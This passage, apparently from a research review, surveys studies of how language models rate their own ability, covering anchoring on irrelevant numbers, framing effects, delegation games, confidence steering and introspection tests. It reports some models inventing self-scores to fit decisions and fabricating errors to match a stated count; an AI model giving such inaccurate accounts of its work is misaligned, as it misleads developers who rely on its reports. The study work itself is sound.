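A further weakness of the computer-use ratings is that the baseline asked about an action the model might take, while the other formats asked about one it had already taken. People tend to judge a risk as smaller once they have taken it and nothing has gone wrong, so some of the drop may come from asking about a past action rather than from ownership. The researchers also left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, and those models might have given quite different ratings. Neither problem affects the comparison of GPT-5's patches.

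These results show that self-ratings depend on more than the last information in the prompt. Text in the context often changes ratings far more than it should, sometimes even when it carries no evidence. But models gave agreeing and opposing advice different weights in the same position, and they rated the same patch differently depending on whose turn it appeared in. Recency may still make an objection more influential. The latitude experiment never put the advice before the model's own answer, so it can't show how much of the extra weight on disagreement came from its being the last thing the model read.

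## Experiments with numbers and wording that carry no evidence

A bad test report or an objection usually justifies some change in a self-rating, and researchers have to work out how much. A number from a slot machine justifies no change, because it is equally likely to come up whatever the truth is. Any systematic movement towards it is therefore anchoring. These experiments change only the prompt, so they test the prompt version of the claim. But most of them ask about facts, such as the weight of a pelican, rather than the model's own ability.

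It is also easy to pick a number that carries some evidence by accident. A slot machine's figure carries none, but asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords gives a slight hint, because people who ask such questions tend to pick a figure roughly near the right answer. A model that moves its estimate a little towards 2,500 may be making a sensible guess about how the person asking chose the number.

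### How far irrelevant numbers move factual estimates

Huang and colleagues put 60 questions in the fjord format and 40 in the slot-machine format to 11 models, asking each question 100 times per condition for most models. They counted a fjord-type question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the anchor index was above 0.4. A slot-machine question counted if the irrelevant number changed the answers significantly and by more than 20 per cent on average. Some of the results:

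| Model | Average anchor index, fjord format | Questions anchored, fjord format | Questions anchored, slot-machine format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

The larger models reacted much less to a slot machine than to a figure in the question, as one would expect if they took that figure as a hint. But the two formats have different thresholds, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

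These figures probably overstate anchoring. The index ignores direction, so a model that moves away from the anchor scores as if it had moved towards it. The slot-machine measure doesn't include the anchor's value, and it also rises with ordinary variation between two answers to the same question. The researchers also chose questions that models were unlikely to know the answers to.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used an index that keeps the direction:

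anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

With logarithms, an estimate of twice the true value counts as equally far off as an estimate of half. Jhang set the high anchor at 1.5 times the true answer and the low anchor at the true answer divided by 1.5. If the answer is 120, the anchors are 180 and 80. A model that answers 130 after the high anchor and 110 after the low one has an index of 0.167/0.811, or 0.21.

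Each model answered 50 factual questions. In one condition the prompt described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and in another it said the same figure came from a reliable source. With random numbers, Qwen3-8B, a small model run without reasoning, had an index of about 0.95. In the example above, that would mean answers of roughly 176 and 82, nearly the same as the anchors. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.04, which would mean answers of about 122 and 118. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices.

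A small anchoring index can mean that a model is unaffected by irrelevant numbers or that it can already answer the questions. GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many correctly in a trial run that Jhang dropped it from the formal anchoring tests. Sonnet 5.5 was kept, and its test found no reliable anchoring on random numbers. This result is better evidence than GPT-6.1 Sol's that some current models resist such numbers, although 30 of the 50 questions came from a dataset Huang and colleagues had published, which newer models may have seen in training.

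### Confidence and the route from number to answer

Irrelevant numbers sway a model less when it is confident. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, compared several versions of Llama and Qwen and found this pattern whether or not the models were right.

An irrelevant number could shift a model's self-rating if the model mistook it for weak evidence. Suppose a model rates itself at 0.70, then sees an irrelevant 0.20 and treats it as the pass rate on two tasks. If its prior carries as much weight as 20 tasks, the rating falls to 14.4/22, or 0.65. If its prior carries only as much weight as five, the rating falls to 3.9/7, or 0.56. Both changes are unjustified, but the second is about three times as large. Resistance to an anchor therefore suggests that the model's self-rating is firm, but the rating could still be badly wrong.

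In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) then looked for the source of the effect inside four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 factual questions with nine answer options, preceded by a sentence about a slot machine showing a number, which was either a low or a high anchor. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. The answer options ran from the low anchor to the high one, so adding the average shifts in the two directions gives a rough anchor index. The index is 0.34 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, 0.25 for the version without instruction tuning, and less than 0.1 for both versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

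The researchers ran the control prompt but replaced the model's internal activity with activity recorded under the anchored prompt, except in a chosen set of connections. If the model's preference for the right answer over the anchor recovered, those connections carried most of the anchor's effect. Sets of connections between components reproduced the effect much better than sets of whole components. The connections that did so were mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen, and in earlier layers in Llama. Huang and colleagues had located anchoring in the early layers, so the location seems to vary between model families.

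High and low anchors seem to affect answers through much the same route. About two thirds of the most important connections for one were also among the most important for the other, and connections chosen with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. Instruction tuning left the route at about the same depth in the model but changed which connections mattered most, so a repair to one version of a model might not work on the next. The test was multiple choice, with the anchor always among the options, so the route may be different when a model writes its own number.

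### Attempts to remove the effect

In tests by Huang and colleagues, reasoning models were the least anchored overall. Reasoning might reduce anchoring, as thinking harder is supposed to do in people, but these models were also large and recent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Kraishan (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* by pairing reasoning models with versions that didn't reason. The seven models read management scenarios with and without a feature that should not affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number, and answered on a numbered scale. Adding an irrelevant number moved the answers towards it by an average of 0.163 of the scale's length, or more than one and a half steps on an 11-point scale. This anchoring appeared in every model, with averages from 0.11 to 0.20.

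Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring, but this result is limited because the settings meant to control the length of reasoning mostly failed. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words) at all three non-zero settings, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned for longer when Kraishan allowed it to, and even its averages stayed below about 800 tokens. Only five of the 30 scenarios tested anchoring, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

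Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but by only 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect. The reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

As a remedy, Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. This lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20, so applying it to every model would make some of them worse.

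### Numbers that the prompt presents as true

The largest effects come from an experiment in which the prompt presented a false number as fact. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to list the grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. One prompt overstated the number of errors in each passage by two, and another understated it by two.

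GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed their reported totals by 3.3 to 3.7 errors, or 82 to 94 per cent of that difference. GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many on average when it was given no number, but it repeated the inflated figure exactly every time it was given one. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their totals by only about 0.2 and 0.1 errors. They reported too few errors under every prompt, so Yang doesn't treat these small changes as proof that they resist anchors.

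The models also changed their lists of errors to fit the number they were given. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it listed the same error and five unsupported ones. In a second test, stating the true number in the prompt made the models' totals much more accurate but improved their corrections only slightly, so the totals alone would have exaggerated how much their proofreading improved.

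Some change is justified here, because a user who says that a text has exactly six errors may well know. Yang also acknowledges that the design can't distinguish anchoring from following instructions. The result is relevant to self-ratings because a developer who writes "you usually pass 20 per cent of these" is making the same kind of statement. A model that adopts the figure might be anchoring, trusting the developer or doing what it thinks the developer wants.

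### A tool that promises relief

Wording can also change without adding evidence. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, proposes testing whether a model's self-report stays the same when only the wording around a task changes, as a faithful report should. Szeider gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 a data-submission task that was secretly impossible because the system rejected every attempt with a new complaint. With every action, the models had to rate their discomfort from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

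The models could also use a second tool. In one condition its description said that it cleared "processing strain" and returned the system to a neutral state. In the control condition it was an ordinary status check. Neither did anything to the task. Szeider ran each model ten times per condition and compared the rating a model gave when it used the tool with the one it gave at the next action. Three follow-up conditions varied where the soothing words appeared or told the models to ignore them:

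| Model | Relief tool | Status check | Relief words in description only | Relief words in reply only | Relief tool, told to ignore the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 | too few uses |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 | never used it |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −1.12 |

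Discomfort ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after the relief tool. Szeider concludes that all four models fail the test. That is a little strong for GPT-5.1, whose rating did not fall significantly more after the relief tool than after a status check. Its rating started at only about 2, so it had little room to fall.

The models chose when to use the relief tool, and its description suggested using it when strain was high. Ratings taken at a peak tend to fall afterwards anyway. Szeider answers that the models also chose when to check the status, but nothing in that tool's description suggested waiting for a peak. Comparing whole sessions avoids this problem. From the first ten actions to the later part of a session, Grok 4's discomfort rose by 2.78 points with the status check and 1.26 with the relief tool, and Opus 4.5's rose by 1.60 and 0.65 respectively. The difference for Gemini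 2.5 Pro was small.

A model that believes a tool's description has some reason to report less strain after using it. The most informative condition is therefore the one in which Szeider told the models that the soothing language was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task. The models no longer had a reason to give lower ratings, but the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still fell. Gemini's figure in the table is uncertain because the statistical model gave little weight to one long run with almost no change. The plain average was −1.71.

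Szeider argues that these results don't look like simple anchoring on words such as "baseline", because the tool's description had more effect than its reply. But the description also contained "baseline" and several similar words. Every follow-up condition also kept the idea of a reset, and even the "neutral" description included a promise of a fresh start, so it is hard to tell which words mattered.

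Szeider allows that the description could have changed something inside the model, which the model then reported correctly, just as a patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really feel less pain. Either way, the rating doesn't indicate how the task is going. The ratings were of discomfort rather than ability, but Szeider suggests running the same test on confidence, with a useless tool described as boosting it.

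### Tasks with altered details

In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) tested models' judgements of their own ability by making small changes to problems. They asked four models to write science, technology, engineering and medical problems that the models were sure they could solve, 34 in each field. They then made three altered versions of every problem. In the first, another model swapped technical terms for related ones; in the second, a translation program put the instructions into German, French or Spanish; and in the third, a script changed the numbers by about 15 per cent. Each model then had to solve its altered problems or say they were beyond its ability.

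GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rejected 79 per cent of them, Mistral Large 58 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46 per cent. Kale and Nadadur infer that the models had been confident because they had memorised similar problems and mistook this for an ability to reason about them. If so, these self-assessments depended more on surface details than on ability.

A changed problem may be harder, though, or even impossible. If a script enlarges all three angles of a triangle by 15 per cent, they add up to 207 degrees, and a model is right to call the problem infeasible. The researchers checked only 10 per cent of the altered problems by hand. They also didn't report whether the models could solve the problems they rejected, which would show whether the rejections were mistakes. They used different prompts for the first and second judgements, so some models might have rejected even the unaltered problems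 with the second prompt.

The published scores also contain an error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 0.32 overall on Kale and Nadadur's separate measure of inconsistency but between 0.36 and 0.48 in each of the four fields, which is impossible if the overall score is an average of the four. The error doesn't directly affect the rejection rates, but it is a reason to treat them with caution. The experiment shows that these models' judgements of feasibility were unstable, but it is much weaker evidence that they were wrong.

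### From facts to self-ratings

The best reason to expect irrelevant numbers to move self-ratings is that models' estimates of their own ability are often uncertain, and uncertain estimates move most. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's very different predictions for two similar exams suggest that its estimate is uncertain. The small study by Harshavardhan fits this. Claude's confidence fell from about 87 to 78 per cent on open-ended questions, while ratings that began near 100 hardly moved.

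There is also some direct evidence that wording with no bearing on an answer can change a model's confidence in it. Sanz-Guerrero (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented a model's answer as if the user had written it and then asked for a confidence rating. Overconfidence fell significantly and calibration improved by up to 26 per cent. The new label carried no information about whether the answer was right, so a perfect rater would have given the same rating. But these models started out overconfident, so the unjustified change made their ratings more accurate. Szeider also cites a 2025 study by Stephen Obadinma and Xiaodan Zhu, in which adversarial prompts made models' stated confidence match their accuracy less closely. Neither experiment used an irrelevant number, so they are better evidence that self-ratings are easy to change than that models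 anchor on numbers.

Self-ratings may be less prone to anchoring than factual estimates. Models tend to give the same few confidence values, and a model that answers "95" out of habit may do so whatever number a slot machine shows. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions even after repeated failures at paid tasks, so its self-assessment seems firm as well as too high, and firm estimates are harder to anchor. The factual experiments also used questions that researchers had picked for being unfamiliar, whereas "how confident are you?" probably appears many times in training data. And if Sonnet 5.5 does ignore random numbers when estimating facts, results from Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are a poor guide to how it would rate itself.

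## Evidence from choices and internal activity

A model that usually answers "95" when asked to rate itself may have better information about its performance than that number conveys. Researchers can look for this information in the probabilities and internal activity behind the model's answers, and in its choices when choosing well depends on knowing which questions it will get right. If these predict performance better than stated ratings do, a poor rating is partly a failure of reporting. Most of these experiments give the model no record of its own results, so they test the prompt version of the claim only indirectly, by showing what a rating depends on before the model sees new evidence.

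### Passing a question to a teammate

Psychologists can't ask an animal how sure it is, so they let it skip difficult trials and check whether it skips the ones it would fail. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) turned this idea into two games and tested 17 language models. In the Delegate Game, the prompt begins with 50 questions, the model's own unmarked answers, and marks showing which questions a fictitious teammate got right. The model then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many right answers as possible for the team.

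In Ackerman's experiment, the model either answered each question itself or passed it to a teammate, and it didn't have to report its confidence. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, so he could check whether it passed the ones it had got wrong. The only score in the prompt was the teammate's, which was the same for every question, so a model that relied on that score alone would have had no basis for choosing which questions to pass.

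A model might still pass on questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after allowing for others, in this case the question's topic, its length and human ratings of its difficulty, among other cues. The correlation between having got a question right and choosing to answer it was at most 0.3 for any model on any of four question sets, and few models showed a reliable effect on all four. How evenly each model had spread its probability over the possible answers in the earlier test predicted the choices better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. These correlations are modest. Squaring them gives the share of the remaining variation in the choices that they account for, which is 9 per cent for 0.3 and 25 per cent for 0.5.

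Surface cues often predicted a model's choices at least as well as its own uncertainty did. Of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, nearly 30 per cent did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both its members, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

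Choices can also hide a model's ability to predict its own failures. Some models, particularly OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Such a model may be able to predict which questions it will get wrong and still answer them itself.

Ackerman then compared the choices with ordinary self-ratings. He asked the models whose answer probabilities he could see how confident they were of getting each question right. Compared with the delegation choices, these ratings were mostly more closely related to surface cues and less closely related to the models' earlier uncertainty. This is fairly direct evidence that self-ratings leave out information that models can use. But the game also gave the models 50 example questions and a teammate to compare themselves with, so the better results may not be due to the models making choices instead of rating themselves.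 When Ackerman replaced delegation with a plain option to pass, the choices depended more on how hard a question looked.

Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave reasons for its choices, and some included invented scores for itself. In one case it claimed to have got 11 of the 50 questions right and delegated, while in others it claimed 32 and answered the question itself. Ackerman suggests that the model was adjusting its score to suit its decision, or its decision to suit its score. The number 32 may also have come from the prompt, because Opus had just counted 18 right answers for the teammate, which leaves 32 wrong ones. If so, Opus based its self-rating on recent information about its teammate.

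### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the earlier test with its own answer blanked out. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have answered. Again, the model doesn't have to describe itself, because its success can be judged from the new answer. Following the latest information isn't enough, because the prompt doesn't include the answer it has to avoid.

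Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the first answer had been "lost in transmission". He scored each model by

lift = (change rate when told it was wrong − change rate in neutral version) / (1 − change rate in neutral version).

If a model changes 20 per cent of its answers in the neutral version and 60 per cent when told they were wrong, its lift is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, which is about the highest any model achieved.

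A model could also raise its change rate by guessing at random, picking an implausible option or making its answers more erratic, so Ackerman checked for all three strategies. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that didn't fit any of them on either multiple-choice question set. When they changed an answer, for instance, they chose their former second choice more often than chance would predict.

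The models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain. If they were predicting their first answer and then avoiding it, they should have changed their confident answers most often, because those are the easiest to predict. The result makes more sense if being told "incorrect" makes whichever option the model favors somewhat less likely, by a similar amount each time, which would change the answer only when the model favored it slightly. This still requires the model to respond to its own preferences, but in a much cruder way than predicting its answer.

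When Ackerman (2026) presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, he acknowledged that the games can't fully rule out surface cues. They also can't rule out the possibility that models learn in training which kinds of question they are good at. Such knowledge could make a self-rating accurate even if the model doesn't monitor the question at hand.

### What drives the decision to answer

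Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for the source of such choices inside the model. GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option questions, then received them again with a fifth option to abstain. Its confidence in the first round, measured from log-probabilities, predicted which questions it would decline in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the questions' difficulty or wording. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

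To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a vector to its activity or subtracting it. They calculated this steering vector as the difference between the model's average activity on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence questions. At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 66.5 per cent of new questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent when steered towards high confidence, compared with 28.2 per cent without steering.

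The effect is very large, but the method partly guaranteed it. The researchers had sorted the questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so the direction they found was bound to be related to abstention. They also attribute 67 per cent of the effect to confidence moving from the abstain option to the real answers. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so saying that confidence moved away from abstaining is nearly the same as saying that Gemma abstained less. The experiment shows that researchers can control the decision to abstain by changing the model's internal activity, but not that this activity represents an estimate of being right.

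Kumaran and colleagues also asked four models for verbal confidence ratings of their first answers. These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than log-probability confidence did, but they still helped predict abstention after the researchers controlled for log-probability confidence. So the verbal ratings contained information about whether a model would abstain that the answer probabilities did not.

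The researchers then looked in Gemma's internal activity just before it answered for hidden information about whether the answer would be right. A simple classifier could predict both kinds of confidence from this activity, but it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for log-probability confidence alone. Gemma's answer probabilities therefore seem to contain most of the information about correctness that the researchers could find, though a more powerful classifier might find more.

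### Standing by an answer and being right

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), published three months later, compared how well a model's confidence rating predicts whether its answer is correct and whether it will commit to that answer. In the first phase, the model answered a question, and a separate prompt then showed it the answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The model gave one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or a number from 0 to 100. It didn't yet know that it could later abstain. In the second phase, it saw its answer again and either committed to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or abstained.

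Kumaran measured how well each kind of confidence predicted the two outcomes on the same questions, and subtracted one score from the other:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

If a rating separates answers the model will withdraw from those it will keep with an AUROC of 0.75, and wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.60, the gap is 0.15. Four models answered without reasoning on two question sets, which gave eight combinations:

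| Kind of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Range of decision–truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Verbal, numbers | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Log-probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for numbers excludes one combination in which Gemma 4 almost always answered 100. The pattern for verbal confidence also appeared in reasoning models, where the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. Log-probability confidence is a poor standard of comparison for these models because, after a long chain of reasoning, they give their final answer a probability near 1 whether or not it is right. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability confidence in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two.

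A positive gap doesn't by itself show that a rating measures something other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model rates ten answers at 0.9 and gets nine right, rates ten others at 0.5 and gets five right, and abstains whenever its rating is below 0.7. Its ratings predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74, because they can't separate right from wrong answers within each group of ten. The gap is 0.26, as large as any in the table, even though the ratings are perfectly calibrated.

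Kumaran therefore removed what the two kinds of confidence have in common. For each combination of model and question set, he fitted a straight line that predicted verbal confidence from log-probability confidence, then subtracted the prediction from the actual rating. If a model gives a rating of 0.85 where the line predicts 0.70, the remainder is 0.15. For ratings given as labels, this remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When he instead predicted log-probability confidence from verbal confidence, the remainder predicted both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and abstention (0.63).

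He concludes that a verbal rating contains a separate component for readiness to commit and isn't just a noisy estimate of correctness. But his results also fit the "noisy estimate" account as he describes it, in which the model abstains whenever its verbal confidence falls below a threshold. Noise that lowered the rating would also make the model abstain, so the part of the rating that log-probability confidence doesn't explain would predict abstention but not correctness, as it did. The test can distinguish the two accounts only if the noise affects the rating the model gives but not whether it abstains. The results do show that what verbal confidence adds to log-probability confidence helps predict the model's next decision but hardly helps predict whether the model is right.

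The comparison is also biased towards verbal confidence as a predictor of the decision. The model could see its own answer when it rated its confidence and when it decided whether to commit, but the log-probabilities came from a prompt it hadn't yet answered. Seeing an answer raises a model's confidence in it, as the choice-supportive bias in the latitude experiment showed, and this could affect both the rating and the decision. Log-probabilities for "true" and "false", taken after the model had seen its answer, would make a fairer comparison.

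### Signs of the decision before the question

Kumaran then recorded the activity of Gemma 4 31B just after its answer, before the prompt that offered it the option to abstain. From this activity, a simple classifier predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. With activity from the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared once the answer was in the context.

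Any model's activity should predict its own decision better than it predicts whether its answer is correct, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is not very surprising. Gemma's decision depends only on Gemma and the prompt, while the correctness of its answer also depends on facts it may not know. The directions for decision and correctness were also nearly orthogonal, but as with harmfulness and self-assessment, this is weak evidence that the two are separate.

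The steering experiment is better evidence. Kumaran computed one direction from the answers with the highest and lowest verbal confidence, and another from those with the highest and lowest log-probability confidence. He then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along what remained of the verbal direction made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it abstained on only about 15 per cent of questions to begin with. Steering it along what remained of the log-probability direction also changed how often it abstained.

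Verbal ratings and decisions to abstain therefore seem to share an internal cause that the answer probabilities don't fully capture. Kumaran does not claim that the rating itself causes the decision. He could run this version of the experiment on only one model, because in Gemma 3 the two directions were too similar to separate.

### A third possibility

A self-rating might reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer, rather than its performance or the latest information it was shown. Kumaran found that ratings predicted the model's decision better than they predicted whether its answer was correct. The prompts contained no test report, objection or misleading number that could explain this. The same possibility would also explain why some ratings hardly change after bad news. GPT-4.1 kept accepting paid contracts after repeated failures, and its predictions stayed high. If its ratings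 reflected its willingness to go ahead, a list of failures would lower them only if it also made the model less willing.

Readiness is related to performance. Every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points among the models that didn't reason. A rating that followed readiness would therefore be somewhat informative about correctness, as verbal ratings are. But it could still mislead a developer, because low ratings would mark the tasks an agent was inclined to decline, and the agent might be inclined to attempt many tasks it would fail.

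Recent text can also affect a model's readiness to commit to an answer. Kumaran's models abstained less when he removed a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". He had collected the confidence ratings before that warning appeared, so the study can't show whether it would have lowered them too. If it did, the ratings would have changed in response to text that contained no evidence about the model's ability.

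### Predicting oneself better than another model can

A model's rating of itself can predict its performance without coming from any special access to its own workings, because another system might have reached the same rating from the question or the training data. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) therefore count a fact that a model reports about itself as introspective only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, would not report it. In one of their examples, a model says "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the model has received a lot of negative feedback on multiplication, the statement probably isn't introspective, because another model could have drawn the same conclusion from the feedback.

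Under this definition, a self-rating that changes in response to a test report isn't introspective, even when the change is exactly what Bayes' rule requires. A model can therefore recalibrate well without introspection, by reading its results as an outsider would.

Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether the answer would be an even number or what its second character would be, without reasoning in writing first. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. The researchers then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour and compared how well each predicted that behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally more capable.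 Kadavath and colleagues had found that models had only a small advantage in predicting themselves.

Another experiment concerns the training version of the claim. Binder and colleagues took a model that could already predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it to behave differently, without giving it any examples of predictions about the new behaviour. Its self-predictions changed to match. They suggest that a model might predict itself by working out its answer internally and then reporting a feature of it. Such predictions would follow any change in behaviour, whatever the latest training data contained. But working out an answer doesn't reveal whether it is right, so a model could predict itself well and still overestimate its ability. The models also failed to predict their behaviour on long outputs, such as stories.

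*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reviews several of these studies. It reports that Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that, to count as introspecting, a model should have to describe itself more accurately than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They found that some apparent successes did not meet this condition. Other teams trained models to describe their internal activity, and found that models explained their own activity better than other models could. Singh and colleagues think this is unsurprising, because a model is built to process its own internal activity and would need extra training to interpret another's. They also point out that Binder's models had been trained to predict themselves, so their success doesn't show that models without this training can do so.

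### Introspection or noticing something odd

Singh and colleagues tested two kinds of evidence for introspection in models without such training. One came from experiments in which researchers sorted texts into two groups according to the model's internal activity while it read them. The model then saw examples from each group and had to classify new texts. A simple classifier that saw only the input did about as well as the model, so the model's success may not have required access to its own activity. When Singh and colleagues sorted the texts using an internal direction derived from randomly shuffled labels, the groups no longer matched anything meaningful in the texts, and the models did little better than if they had always picked the more common group.

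The other experiment adapted work by Jack Lindsey, who reported in 2025 that Claude models could sometimes detect when he had injected a concept into their internal activity. A model might pass this test by noticing that something was unusual, without being able to tell that the change was internal. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they left the activity unchanged and put a misleading statement in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept. They asked the models about trials with an injected concept, trials with a misleading prompt, and trials with neither.

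When the only possible answers were "injected" and "not injected", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B rarely reported an injection on ordinary trials and detected some of the real ones. But they also reported injections when the researchers had only changed the prompt. When the models could choose between an injection, a changed prompt and no interference, they could not reliably tell an injection from a changed prompt. Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that its activity had been changed, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

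The same ambiguity affects self-ratings. A model whose confidence drops during a difficult task may have detected that it is doing badly, or it may have reacted to something unusual in the text, such as a string of error messages. A rating based on such cues would often be right, since error messages often accompany failure, but it would be wrong when the work was sound despite alarming text or flawed despite normal-looking text.

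A model that can't identify the source of an anomaly may still have some access to its internal activity. A person can notice that their thinking is muddled without knowing whether the cause is tiredness or a confusing conversation. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some prompt could probably produce almost the same internal activity as an injection, in which case no model could distinguish the two. Their results depended somewhat on the wording of the instructions, and they couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

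## Experimental designs that separate anchoring from recalibration

When a model sees only accurate records of its results, it is hard to tell whether it is copying them or learning from them. An experimenter can separate the two by sometimes showing the model better or worse results than it actually got.

### Crossing performance with the record

To test the prompt version of the claim, the experimenter independently varies the model's actual performance and the log of past results it is shown. The model first attempts several hundred Python tasks, a few times each, and the experimenter sorts them into two pools, one where it passes 80 per cent and one where it passes 40 per cent. Later the model sees sample tasks from one pool, reads a log showing either 16 or 8 passes in 20 earlier attempts at such tasks, and estimates what share of them it will pass. Each log appears equally often with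 each pool, so half of the logs are false. The log should give only task numbers and results, because a model that could see its old code might notice that the marks were wrong.

Three simple raters would give these answers:

| Actual performance | Record shown | Follows reality | Copies the record | Weights both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
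| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The top and bottom rows, where the record is true, can't distinguish anchoring from recalibration. Most experiments that show models their own results have only those two rows.

A regression over all the trials summarises the pattern:

rating = a + b × actual performance + c × shown performance + error.

The coefficient *b* is how far the rating moves with actual performance when the record stays the same, and *c* is how far it moves with the record when performance stays the same. A rater that follows actual performance has *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, one that copies the record has *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, and one that weights them equally has 0.5 for both.

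Real models probably won't fit these patterns exactly. If a model's average ratings in the four rows were 0.80, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.55, then *b* would be 0.25, *c* 0.375 and *a* 0.30. Since *b* and *c* add up to 0.625, the remaining weight of 0.375 goes to a fixed value of 0.30/0.375, or 0.80. The model's ratings would combine a little self-knowledge, somewhat more copying and a default answer of 80 per cent. If a model answered 95 per cent whatever it saw, *b* and *c* would both be zero, but this would not show that it had resisted the false record.

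A large *b* can also be misleading, because the tasks in the pool with the lower pass rate may simply look harder. A model could rate itself lower on them from their appearance alone, without using any information about its own ability. One remedy is to find two models and two pools such that one model passes 80 per cent of pool A and 40 per cent of pool B, while the other does the reverse. Ratings based only on appearance would then be the same for both models on each pool, and *b* would be zero.

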